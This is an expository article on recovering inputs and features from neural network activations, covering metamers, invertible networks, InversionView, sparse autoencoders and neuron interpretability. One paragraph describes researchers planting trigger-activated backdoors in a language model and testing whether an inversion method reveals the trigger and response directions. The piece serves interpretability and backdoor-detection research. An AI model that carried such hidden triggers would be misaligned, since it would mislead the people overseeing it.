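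A more realistic reconstruction can be less accurate. When FIA-Flow, an older method, used five generation steps instead of one on features from the network ConvNeXt, its perceptual error fell from 0.201 to 0.186, but its pixel accuracy also fell slightly. Perera and colleagues suggest that a camera could send only features to a server, which would rebuild the picture if someone wanted to check an alert. That person could not tell from the picture which details came from the camera, and a face or license plate could look sharp but be wrong. Drawing several samples would help, because the features don't determine any detail that changes between them.

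Another check is to change the prior. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) inverts features with three priors of increasing strength: direct pixel optimization, an untrained generator, and a diffusion model trained on photographs. But a weak prior can make the search fail. *Readout Representation* (2025) used an untrained generator to invert features from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and often got pictures of a single flat color. CLIP could hardly match images with captions if its features recorded only a color, so the problem is more likely in the search than in the features.

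How much of an image the features determine also depends on training. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) compared SigLIP with SigLIP2, two related model families with different training objectives. They found that encoders trained on image-based tasks retain significantly more of the image than encoders trained only to match images with text.

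### Model metamers

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) deliberately left out the naturalness penalty. In perception research, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. A model metamer is an image or sound that produces nearly the same activations as a natural one at some stage of a network.

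The researchers took 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, chair and truck. For each photograph and each chosen stage, they adjusted random noise for 24,000 steps to match the photograph's activations at that stage. They kept the result only if it matched much better than random pairs of images do and the network put it in the same category as the photograph. In these networks, images that match at one stage also match at all later stages. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then picked one of the 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

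In an earlier laboratory test, people classified natural photographs correctly 89% of the time, and the online participants did at least as well. For most networks, the online participants could also recognize metamers from early stages. Recognition then fell from stage to stage and was close to guessing at the end, and many of the late metamers looked like noise. The same decline occurred for all ten standard image networks, five of which were trained on larger datasets, and for four networks trained without labels. It also occurred for two speech networks, where listeners had to identify a word.

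When Feather and colleagues added Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalties to the search, people recognized more of AlexNet's metamers, though still far fewer than natural images. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, improved recognition more than the penalties did, but people still could not fully recognize the late-stage metamers.

Other networks generally misclassified the metamers from the late stages of ResNet50, a widely used classifier. Across 219 stages of various image networks, people tended to recognize the metamers that other networks classified correctly. This suggests that many of the invariances are specific to one network. If recognizing a bear required ignoring the difference between a bear and this particular noise, other networks that recognize bears should ignore that difference too.

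The experiment shows that images unrecognizable to people can have almost the same activations as a photograph. It doesn't measure what share of the images with matching activations are unrecognizable, because the search doesn't sample them evenly. The matches are also approximate, so calling two activations the same requires a distance threshold. And a network can pass the test without resembling human vision, as one that copied its input would.

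An image that matches a photograph in several networks at once must lie where their preimages overlap, so it should not reflect the peculiarities of any one network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that matching several convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, produced natural-looking, recognizable metamers. The method did not work for transformers. Even adversarially trained ones produced metamers that looked natural but that people seldom recognized.

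In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) compared 80 networks from 15 architecture families. They fitted each network's features to predict brain responses to photographs, then made metamers that preserved the predictions of every network in one target family. An error of 0 means identical predictions, and 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated photographs. The average error was 0.087 within the target family and 0.413 in the other families. Some gap is inevitable because the search only constrained predictions in the target family. Still, networks that predict the same brain data can be insensitive to quite different changes to an image.

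### Networks that are bijective by design

A network can classify images well without losing any information in its layers. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built i-RevNet, a network in which every layer has an exact inverse. Each layer splits its input into two halves, a and b, and outputs b and a + F(b), where F can include ReLU and other many-to-one steps. Running the layer backwards means computing F(b) again and subtracting it to recover a.

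For example, let F(b) be ReLU(b − 5). The image (3, 7) becomes (7, 5), because F(7) is 2 and 3 + 2 is 5. Subtracting F(7) from 5 recovers the 3. F gives 0 for every b below 5, but the layer can still be inverted because it also passes on b itself. Instead of pooling, i-RevNet rearranges the pixels into a smaller grid with more values at each point.

The bijective version misclassified 26.7% of test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, compared with 24.7% for an ordinary ResNet of similar size. An injective version matched the ResNet's error rate but had seven times as many parameters. Running the bijective network backwards recovered photographs with a relative error of about three parts in a million.

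The inverse is unique but unstable. Near a typical photograph, 10,000 of the roughly 150,000 directions in which the image can change accounted for 97% of the network's response to small changes. Changes in the other directions barely affect the representation, so a small error in the representation can correspond to a large change in the image.

i-RevNet still ends with a many-to-one step that reduces everything to 1,000 class scores. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, used a similar network to see what such a step ignores. Their network outputs as many numbers as the image contains. The first 1,000 are the logits, and the rest play no part in the classification. The researchers combined the logits of one photograph with the unused numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image had exactly the first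 photograph's logits but looked like the second. They could do this with almost any image. A gradient search on an ordinary network, ResNet152, also found images with very different content and nearly the same logits, so the problem is not peculiar to bijective networks.

A network can give the same output even when the object in an image changes. This is the opposite of the better-known kind of adversarial example, in which a change too small for people to notice alters the label. Jacobsen and colleagues call this fault excessive invariance and attribute it to the standard training loss, which does not reward a network for using further evidence once it can predict the label. To test this, they added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, with its position indicating the correct label. A bijective network trained on these images made no errors when the pixel was present, but without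 it misclassified 57% of the digits, even though they were as legible as before.

The researchers then trained a second classifier to predict the digit from the unused numbers, and trained the network to make that classifier fail. This moved evidence about the digit into the logits. The error rate without the pixel fell to 35%. On ordinary digits, changing the unused numbers now altered the handwriting but not the digit.

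Many images share the same label under either kind of training. One of 1,000 labels carries less than 10 bits, and every photograph of a flamingo should get the same one. In a bijective network for 224-by-224 photographs, even fixing all 1,000 logits leaves the other 149,528 output values free to vary, and each choice of those values gives a different image.

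## Reading one activation through the set of inputs that share it

A metamer shows that a network ignores the differences between two particular images. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to language models, using many inputs. It treats the set of inputs that produce an activation as the activation's meaning. The activation encodes what those inputs have in common, and the network has dropped whatever varies among them.

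Suppose that all sentences about John, such as "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog", produce the same activation, and that no sentence about anyone else does. The activation then encodes only that the subject is John. A researcher who trains a probe has to decide beforehand which property to look for, but one who reads through the inputs that share an activation may notice a property that nobody had thought of testing.

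### Finding the set

Exact matches are too rare for this to work directly, since different prompts almost surely produce different last-token states. Huang and colleagues therefore accept near matches. For an activation z, they define the ε-preimage as

{x ∈ X : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}

Here X is the set of allowed inputs, f(x) is the activation that input x produces at the place under study, D measures distance, and ε is a threshold the researcher chooses. In several of the experiments, D is the distance between f(x) and z divided by the length of z, and ε is 0.1.

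There are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so a second model, the decoder, proposes candidates. Huang and colleagues train it on inputs paired with their activations in the original model, so that it learns to generate likely inputs for a given activation. They make its sampling more random than usual, and sometimes add noise to the activation, so that the candidates don't all resemble the original input. They then run each candidate through the original model and measure how far its activation is from z, the activation being read.

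That last step guarantees that every input the researcher counts as a member lies in the ε-preimage. A poor decoder produces more rejected candidates but can't add false members. The step doesn't guarantee that the samples represent the whole set, and missing members make an activation seem to encode more than it does. If the decoder in the example proposed only sentences about John's job, a researcher would wrongly conclude that the activation encodes something about work.

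Huang and colleagues checked completeness directly for a model that adds three-digit numbers. For each of eight activations, they computed the decoder's probability for all 810,000 possible inputs and found no nearby input with a disproportionately low probability. This exhaustive check is impossible for longer texts, but a researcher can still write inputs that lack the supposed common property and see whether any fall inside the set. None did in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

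### Counting letters

The method's clearest demonstration uses a two-layer transformer that counts letters. Given "vvzzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", the model should answer 8, because v occurs eight times before the bar. The model answers correctly on 99.53% of test inputs.

In the first layer, attention at the letter after the bar gathers information from that letter's earlier occurrences. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately, then transforms the result. In one example, the letter is a and it occurs seven times. Before the MLP, every sampled input in the ε-preimage has a as its target letter, but some contain eight a's, at a distance of about 0.065. After the MLP, inputs with seven a's are still within 0.02, while the nearest sampled input with a different count is 0.158 away. So the activation encodes the letter and roughly its count before the MLP, and both precisely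 after it.

In the second layer, attention at the colon copies information from the target letter. For an input with five m's, the ε-preimage at this point includes inputs with five t's and inputs with five g's, but the nearest sampled input whose target letter appears six times is 0.124 away. The activation retains the count but has mostly lost the letter's identity, which the model no longer needs.

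Huang and colleagues tested this account by activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measures how the output changes. The two inputs differed by one letter and so had different counts. Patching the first layer's attention output at the target letter accounted for the whole change in the prediction, and patching the second layer's output at the colon after that added almost nothing. When they patched the colon first, that patch accounted for the whole change. We would expect this if the count travels along a single path from the letter to the colon.

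The account was still incomplete. Longer inputs tend to have higher counts, and position information also affected the answer when the researchers patched in activations from unrelated inputs. The first test could not detect this because inputs that differ by one letter have the same length. The effect is visible in the ε-preimages at the colon, whose members have roughly similar lengths.

### Names, sums and facts

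GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced this ability to 26 attention heads and worked out what each one does, using a variety of specially designed experiments. InversionView gave a different interpretation for only three of them. For two of these, the earlier researchers had guessed that the head copies the position of the repeated name, while the ε-preimages indicated that it copies the name itself.

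The third head seemed to encode almost nothing. Huang and colleagues suggest that it may detect that a sentence has two names and repeats one. Every input they used has that pattern, so comparing inputs inside and outside the ε-preimage can't reveal it. The interpretation therefore depends on the input set X as well as on the activation.

The method exposed a fault in the addition model. When the model is about to write the first digit of the answer, its activations encode both hundreds digits and whether the tens digits carry, but they don't consistently encode whether the ones digits carry. The ones carry affects the first digit only when the tens digits add up to 9, as in 452 + 349 = 801, where the answer would begin with 7 if 2 and 9 didn't carry. The model gets 98.01% of all test sums right but only about 80% of the sums whose tens digits add up to 9, which account for all its mistakes.

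Attention weights alone can mislead about what information a head's output carries. One head put almost all its weight on a single tens digit, an 8, yet the inputs in its ε-preimage had another tens digit of at least 4. A smaller digit there would have changed how the head distributed its attention, so its output carried information about a digit it barely attended to.

Huang and colleagues also studied 25 heads that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, uses to recall facts. The inputs in one activation's ε-preimage shared a connection with Canada. The preimage excluded the University of York, which is in England, but included "U of York". The model's second most likely next word after "U of York is located in" was "Toronto". In *InverseScope*, Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025) later found a more efficient way to feed activations to the decoder and applied the approach to models with up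 to 14 billion parameters.

### Whether the threshold decides the answer

If different prompts always have different last-token states, the exact preimage of such a state contains one prompt, and the state encodes every word of it. Huang and colleagues similarly acknowledge that with ε at zero, an activation that draws on all the earlier text would fit only inputs that begin with that text. So a finding that the network has dropped information depends on ε, which they choose after looking at the samples, at a value where coherent concepts appear.

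One of their examples shows how much this matters. The activation comes from an attention head in the addition model, for the input 550 + 737. Among the sampled inputs, these are the hundreds digits that fall within each threshold:

| ε | Hundreds digits of the two numbers | Apparent content of the activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5, then 7 | both digits and their order |
| 0.05 | 5 and 7, in either order | both digits |
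| 0.1 | 5 with 6 or 7 | a 5, and roughly the other digit |
| 0.15 | 5 with 1, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 | a 5 |

The distance measure matters too. On GPT-2 Small, Huang and colleagues used cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, and set ε to 0.1. With ordinary distance at the same threshold, some of the sampled sets were empty, and they had to raise ε to about 0.4 to get the same interpretation.

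They reply that different thresholds change the level of detail without leading to conflicting conclusions, which is only partly right. A larger ε-preimage contains every smaller one, so a property that all its members share also holds at every lower threshold. Lowering ε therefore can't overturn a claim that an activation encodes something, but it can overturn a claim that the network has dropped something, which is guaranteed to hold only when ε increases. Many of the interesting findings, such as the colon's loss of the letter, are claims that something was dropped.

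A better defense is that later parts of the network can use only differences large enough to read. In the addition model, for example, the activation at the plus sign appears to encode the first two digits of the input, since the sampled inputs nearest to 982 + 347 all begin with 98. But no two inputs give activations more than 0.0184 apart there. When the researchers replaced the activation with its average over the test set, the model's predictions hardly changed, with a KL divergence below one in a million, so the model doesn't use the digits there even though they are present in the activation.

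The same caution applies to probes. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends interventions like this one.

Experiments on larger models also support the idea that small differences often have little effect. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took one prompt's activation after the first layer and changed it in small steps into another prompt's. For unrelated prompts, the model's output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Untrained models showed no jumps, and the jumps became sharper with training and with model size. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that natural activations lie in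 distinct regions and that the layers pull nearby states towards these regions.

But a small step across one of these boundaries can change the output much more than a larger step inside a region. The effect also depends on the step's direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated early activations towards various directions and measured the effect on later layers. By one measure, the most sensitive direction produced about 70 times the response of the least sensitive. In six models, directions for concepts such as wealth or gender also had slightly more effect than blends of two such directions, even after the researchers allowed for each direction's own sensitivity. With their typical fitted value, an even blend has to be about 5% larger to have the same effect. Random directions showed no such difference.

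A single distance can give the wrong reading whatever the threshold. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, u and v, and the next layer computes 0.01u + 10v. The input under study gives (0, 0), a second input gives (0.2, 0) and a third gives (0, 0.05). With ordinary distance and ε at 0.1, the third input is in the ε-preimage and the second isn't, so the activation seems to encode u but not v. But the next layer outputs 0, 0.002 and 0.5 for the three inputs, so its output depends on v and hardly at all on u. Changing ε doesn't help, because any threshold that includes the second input also includes the third. Huang and colleagues list treating all directions equally as a limitation. The ε-preimage is a good source of hypotheses about what a network uses, but testing them requires an intervention such as patching.

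### Inverting any direction

Every observed activation comes from at least one input, but researchers also want to interpret directions that no text produced, such as a steering vector, which they add to a model's hidden states to change its behavior. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write text for any direction in the residual stream, the sequence of hidden states that passes from layer to layer. They call this model a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM).

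The MAEM starts as a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B, and receives the direction as a vector added to its own hidden state. Its training has two stages:

1. It learns from 8 million pairs of directions and texts, much as InversionView's decoder does.
2. It writes new texts, which the unchanged original model then processes. The reward is the highest cosine similarity between the direction and the original model's layer 42 activations over the last 16 tokens.

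The second stage rewards any text that fits the activation, whereas InversionView's decoder learns only to reproduce the original input. With both methods, anyone can check a text by running the original model on it.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested the MAEM on 486 activations from web text that it had not seen in training. They subtracted the average activation before measuring similarity:

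| Source of the text | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| MAEM, one text | 0.759 |
| MAEM, best of 8 | 0.822 |
| MAEM, best of 64 | 0.850 |
| Model trained to describe activations in English, best of 2 | 0.612 |
| Best passage in 10 million tokens of web text | 0.572 |

A similarity of 0.850 is an angle of about 32 degrees. Huang and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.9 for GPT-2 Small, so many of these texts would miss that threshold, although subtracting the average makes the two scales hard to compare. The MAEM's texts averaged a similarity of only 0.05 for random directions. There may be no text that fits most random directions, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

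One example shows why completeness still matters. The original passage said that milk varied from mother to mother. The MAEM's four best texts, with similarities of 0.87 or 0.88, were all about human gut bacteria. Someone who saw only those texts might conclude that the activation encodes guts, but the passage about milk produces the same activation.

The MAEM was trained on English text but generalized to other languages and domains. The researchers compared it with searches of up to 10 million tokens in 21 of these, including program code and mathematics. It did better in 12, worse in 7, and about as well in 2. They also had a language model pick the right concept for each of 334 steering vectors from ten options. The model was right 95.8% of the time when given eight of the MAEM's texts, and 61.4% of the time when given passages found by search.

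De Schamphelaere and colleagues also built backdoors, small additions to the model that make it produce certain words after a trigger. Each backdoor has one direction that detects the trigger and another that writes the response. For triggers such as "Norway" or "violin", 85% of the MAEM's texts for the writing direction contained words from the response, and 69% of its texts for the detecting direction named the trigger. These figures use whichever sign of the direction worked better. With both signs pooled, the figure for the detecting direction falls to 35%. When the trigger was a three-digit number, none of the texts named it.

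The MAEM did less well on features, which are directions that a separate network extracted from the model's activations. For 11% of the 512 features tested, eight texts were typically not enough to activate the feature, and for 6.5% even 64 were not enough. Features for lists and tables failed far more often than features for topics. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that a direction alone may not determine the context in which its feature becomes active. Another language model could write texts that activate the features after seeing examples from real documents, so such texts do exist.

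The texts that did activate a feature were also too similar. When a language model wrote a description of each feature from the MAEM's texts, a judge using the description recognized only 38% of the new passages that activated the feature. With descriptions based on passages from real documents, the judge recognized 71%. The MAEM's training rewards finding one text that fits well, but does not reward covering the rest of the set.

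## Splitting one activation into features

The methods of the previous section read an activation as a whole. But one activation usually reflects several properties of the input, and researchers often want to separate them. To do this, they commonly assume that each feature has its own direction and that the activation is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

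h = Wf

Here h is the activation, W is a matrix with one column for each feature's direction, and f is the list of strengths. Researchers call W the dictionary. Computing h from W and f is simple arithmetic, but interpretability researchers need to go from h back to f.

A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more nearly perpendicular ones. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, which causes some interference between features. If that is right, many different f give the same h.

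### Two explanations of one vector

Suppose a two-dimensional activation has three possible features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. If the first two features each have strength 1, the activation is (1, 1). If only the third is active, with strength √2, the activation is also (1, 1). Mixtures of the two give the same activation, with the third feature at strength t and the other two each at 1 − t/√2. If the three features stand for "blue", "square" and "blue square", the activation does not determine whether the network represents two properties or a single combined one.

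Whenever W has more columns than rows, some nonzero list of strengths n satisfies Wn = 0, so adding any multiple of n to f leaves h unchanged. In the example, n is (1, 1, −√2).

Sparsity can make f unique. If at most k features are active at once and every 2k columns of W are linearly independent, then h determines f. To prove this, suppose that f and f′ each have at most k nonzero entries and that Wf = Wf′. Then W(f − f′) = 0. Since f − f′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, W(f − f′) is a linear combination of at most 2k columns of W. Those columns are independent, so every coefficient is zero and f = f′.

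No two of the three directions in the example are parallel, so any two columns are independent and the condition holds for k = 1. If only one feature can be active, (1, 1) must be the third feature at strength √2. If two can be active, the difference between two candidates can involve all three columns, which are dependent because they lie in a plane, so both explanations of (1, 1) are allowed. If the network actually represented "blue" and "square" separately, someone who assumed k = 1 would still get a single answer, but it would be wrong.

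Here too, restricting the inputs makes a many-to-one map injective. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) call the requirement the spark condition and define it as injectivity on lists with at most k nonzero strengths. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) traces work on the known-dictionary version of this problem to compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements.

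The condition is easy to meet in high dimensions. With 768 dimensions and 40 active features, every 80 columns must be independent, and randomly chosen directions satisfy this with probability one. Finding f is harder, because there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 features from a dictionary of 4,096. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello note in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that the general problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast method that always works.

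The answer can also be unstable. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) are independent, but an error of 0.01 in one coordinate is enough to mistake one feature for the other. Compressed sensing therefore uses a stronger condition, the restricted isometry property:

(1 − δ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Wf‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖f‖²

If this holds with a small δ for the difference between any two sparse lists, lists that are far apart give activations that are far apart. For the two nearly parallel directions, the difference (1, −1) has a squared length of 2 but produces an activation whose squared length is only 0.0001, so δ must be almost 1.

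### When the dictionary is unknown too

Researchers don't know a network's dictionary in advance, so they must work out both W and f from activations alone. This adds a second ambiguity, some of which is harmless. Reordering the features changes nothing of interest, and neither does doubling a feature's direction vector while halving its strength. If strengths can be negative, flipping the sign of both is also harmless.

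Other differences between dictionaries change the explanation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe each of the nine colored shapes using two active features, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one active feature. Both dictionaries reproduce every activation exactly, and no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. A preference for sparsity favors the nine combinations, even if the network computes color and shape separately.

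Song and colleagues cite a theorem about two dictionaries of the same size that both satisfy the spark condition. If both exactly reproduce a sufficiently varied set of activations, with at most k active features for each activation, they differ only harmlessly, in the order and scale of their features. The theorem guarantees that such a set exists with k·C(d, k)² activations, where d is the number of features and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For 4,096 features with 40 active, that is more than 10¹⁹⁴ activations, far too many to collect. Much less data may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also assumes a fixed dictionary size, so it can't help choose between six features and nine.

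### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers first hoped to avoid this by interpreting individual neurons. Many gave up because neurons often respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, a property called polysemanticity (Anthropic, 2023). One neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual alternative is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on another network's activations. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of strengths f, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies f by a learned dictionary and adds a constant vector to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimizes

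‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(f)

where S(f) penalizes lists that are not sparse and λ sets the weight of that penalty. A common choice for S is the sum of the strengths. In the two-dimensional example, this is 2 for "blue" plus "square" and √2 for "blue square", so the penalty favors the combined feature. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest strengths.

An SAE's encoder is a function, so it returns one set of features for each activation even if several sets would fit. Researchers have to train more than one SAE to find out whether that set is unique.

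### Changing the seed and the size

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. Paulo and Belrose then paired the features of one SAE with those of the other to make the paired directions as similar as possible on average. They did this separately for the encoder and the decoder, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

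Only 42% of the features were shared. For an SAE with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. The test is fairly lenient, since a cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight SAEs.

Some of the unmatched features were understandable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it would be active. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. So an understandable feature may appear in one run and not in another.

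Leask and colleagues instead varied the size of the dictionary to look for canonical units, meaning features that are unique, complete and impossible to break into smaller ones. They took eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and inserted features from the larger SAEs into the smaller ones. Some of these features made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. Others improved it because they added information the smaller SAE had missed. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure" that resembled nothing in the SAE with 768.

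The larger SAEs may be more complete, but many of their features were combinations. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini could pick the original feature from five options 73% of the time, using only descriptions of its parts. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The split also doesn't show that the network builds the Einstein feature from these parts.

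### Ambiguity or a failed search

Two runs can disagree even if a unique best dictionary exists, because one or both may not have found it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the training loss. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features if they share an objective, the data become plentiful, training finds the best solution, and that solution is unique up to order. If two real SAEs don't match, any of these conditions could have failed.

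Song and colleagues argue that better training can fix much of the problem. They generated artificial activations with 8 dimensions from 16 random directions, with three active at a time. Any six of these directions are almost surely linearly independent, so the spark condition holds. TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. They used 50,000 examples, fewer than the 940,800 the theorem requires. On activations from a real language model, TopK SAEs trained with different seeds had an average similarity of about 0.80.

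An average similarity of 0.80 can coexist with many features that have no close match, so it isn't necessarily a better result than 42%. Paulo and Belrose also found TopK SAEs less stable than SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty. In the artificial test, Song and colleagues gave the TopK SAEs the correct number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model.

Nelson and colleagues show that SAEs with similar dictionaries can still split the same activation differently. They prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different features. They then added three changes to TopK SAEs one at a time: allowing negative strengths, penalizing nearly dependent directions, and giving the encoder several steps to find f. They tested these on artificial and real activations, both with 768 dimensions, using SAEs with 4,096 features, 40 of them active.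 The table compares SAEs trained with different seeds. "Active features" is the number of features active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either.

| Method | Artificial data: directions | Artificial data: active features | Pythia-160M: directions | Pythia-160M: active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative strengths | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
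| Penalty added | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Multistep encoder added | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The TopK SAEs on Pythia have about the same average similarity that Song and colleagues report, but an overlap of 0.398 means that two SAEs share only about 23 of the 40 active features. The complete method is nearly perfect on artificial data, where a true dictionary exists. On Pythia it has the lowest reconstruction error but the least reproducible features of the four. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the optimization. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations are not sums of 40 directions from a list of 4,096, in which case there is no true dictionary for the runs to recover.

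A network might, for instance, represent a concept with a plane. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the same plane as (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and if the data have no preferred direction in that plane, neither pair is better. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs of this in 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones differed from run to run, but together they spanned similar subspaces. So the activations may determine a subspace without determining the features inside it. However, these subspaces have an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so knowing the subspace doesn't narrow down the possible features much.

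The unstable features also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active, yet removing the unstable ones worsened the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. Many of the unstable features responded to fragments of words or punctuation. By pooling the features that reappeared most often, the researchers built more stable SAEs that reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones.

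### Back to neurons

Each neuron in a transformer's MLP computes a single number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. The MLP's output is therefore also a sum of the form Wf, apart from any constant term, but here W comes from the model's weights and f contains the neurons' activations. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons per layer and only 4,096 residual stream dimensions, so a researcher generally can't recover the activations from the output alone, but can read them directly with access to the model.

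The meaning of a neuron's activity can still be ambiguous. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the early evidence on this. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, which treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, found that about 90% of these halves had one main job. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations an audit includes and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

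*Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Cammarata now explains the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of a V shape common to both. It also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the best models is still not understood. Hilton's objection is compatible with most neurons having one job, because someone could know each neuron's job without knowing how billions of connections work together.

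*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds the token "John", which connects the seemingly unrelated inputs. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

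So the neuron's effect is much less ambiguous than its cause. Someone who sees the "John" neuron become active knows roughly what it will add, but not whether the text is about hacking or the Bible. This may help explain why, in Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), adding neurons' output vectors changed a model's behavior about as well as trained steering methods did, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

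The neuron basis also seems fairly sparse. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. But in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 models and found a less tidy pattern. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed grew about twentyfold. A large model may therefore use too many neurons to follow by hand, even if each one is easy to describe.

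None of this makes the features of a hidden state unique. The residual stream adds up contributions from many layers of neurons and attention heads. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the residual stream has much more need for compression.

### Predicting interventions without a unique answer

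Researchers using different dictionaries can each predict the effects of their own edits. With the earlier activation (1, 1), removing "blue" leaves (0, 1), and removing "blue square" leaves (0, 0). If a later component uses only the second coordinate, the first edit has no effect on it and the second changes its input from 1 to 0. Both predictions are correct because the component's input depends on the edited vector, not on the dictionary used to describe it. The choice of dictionary determines which edits a researcher will think of trying.

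Ghosh and colleagues found results consistent with this when they compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features closely matched those of the 500-million-token SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet scores stayed nearly the same on a test of whether removing the features tied to one class mainly affects that class. Scores on some other intervention tests varied more but did not improve steadily with more data, and results for removing dangerous knowledge varied widely.

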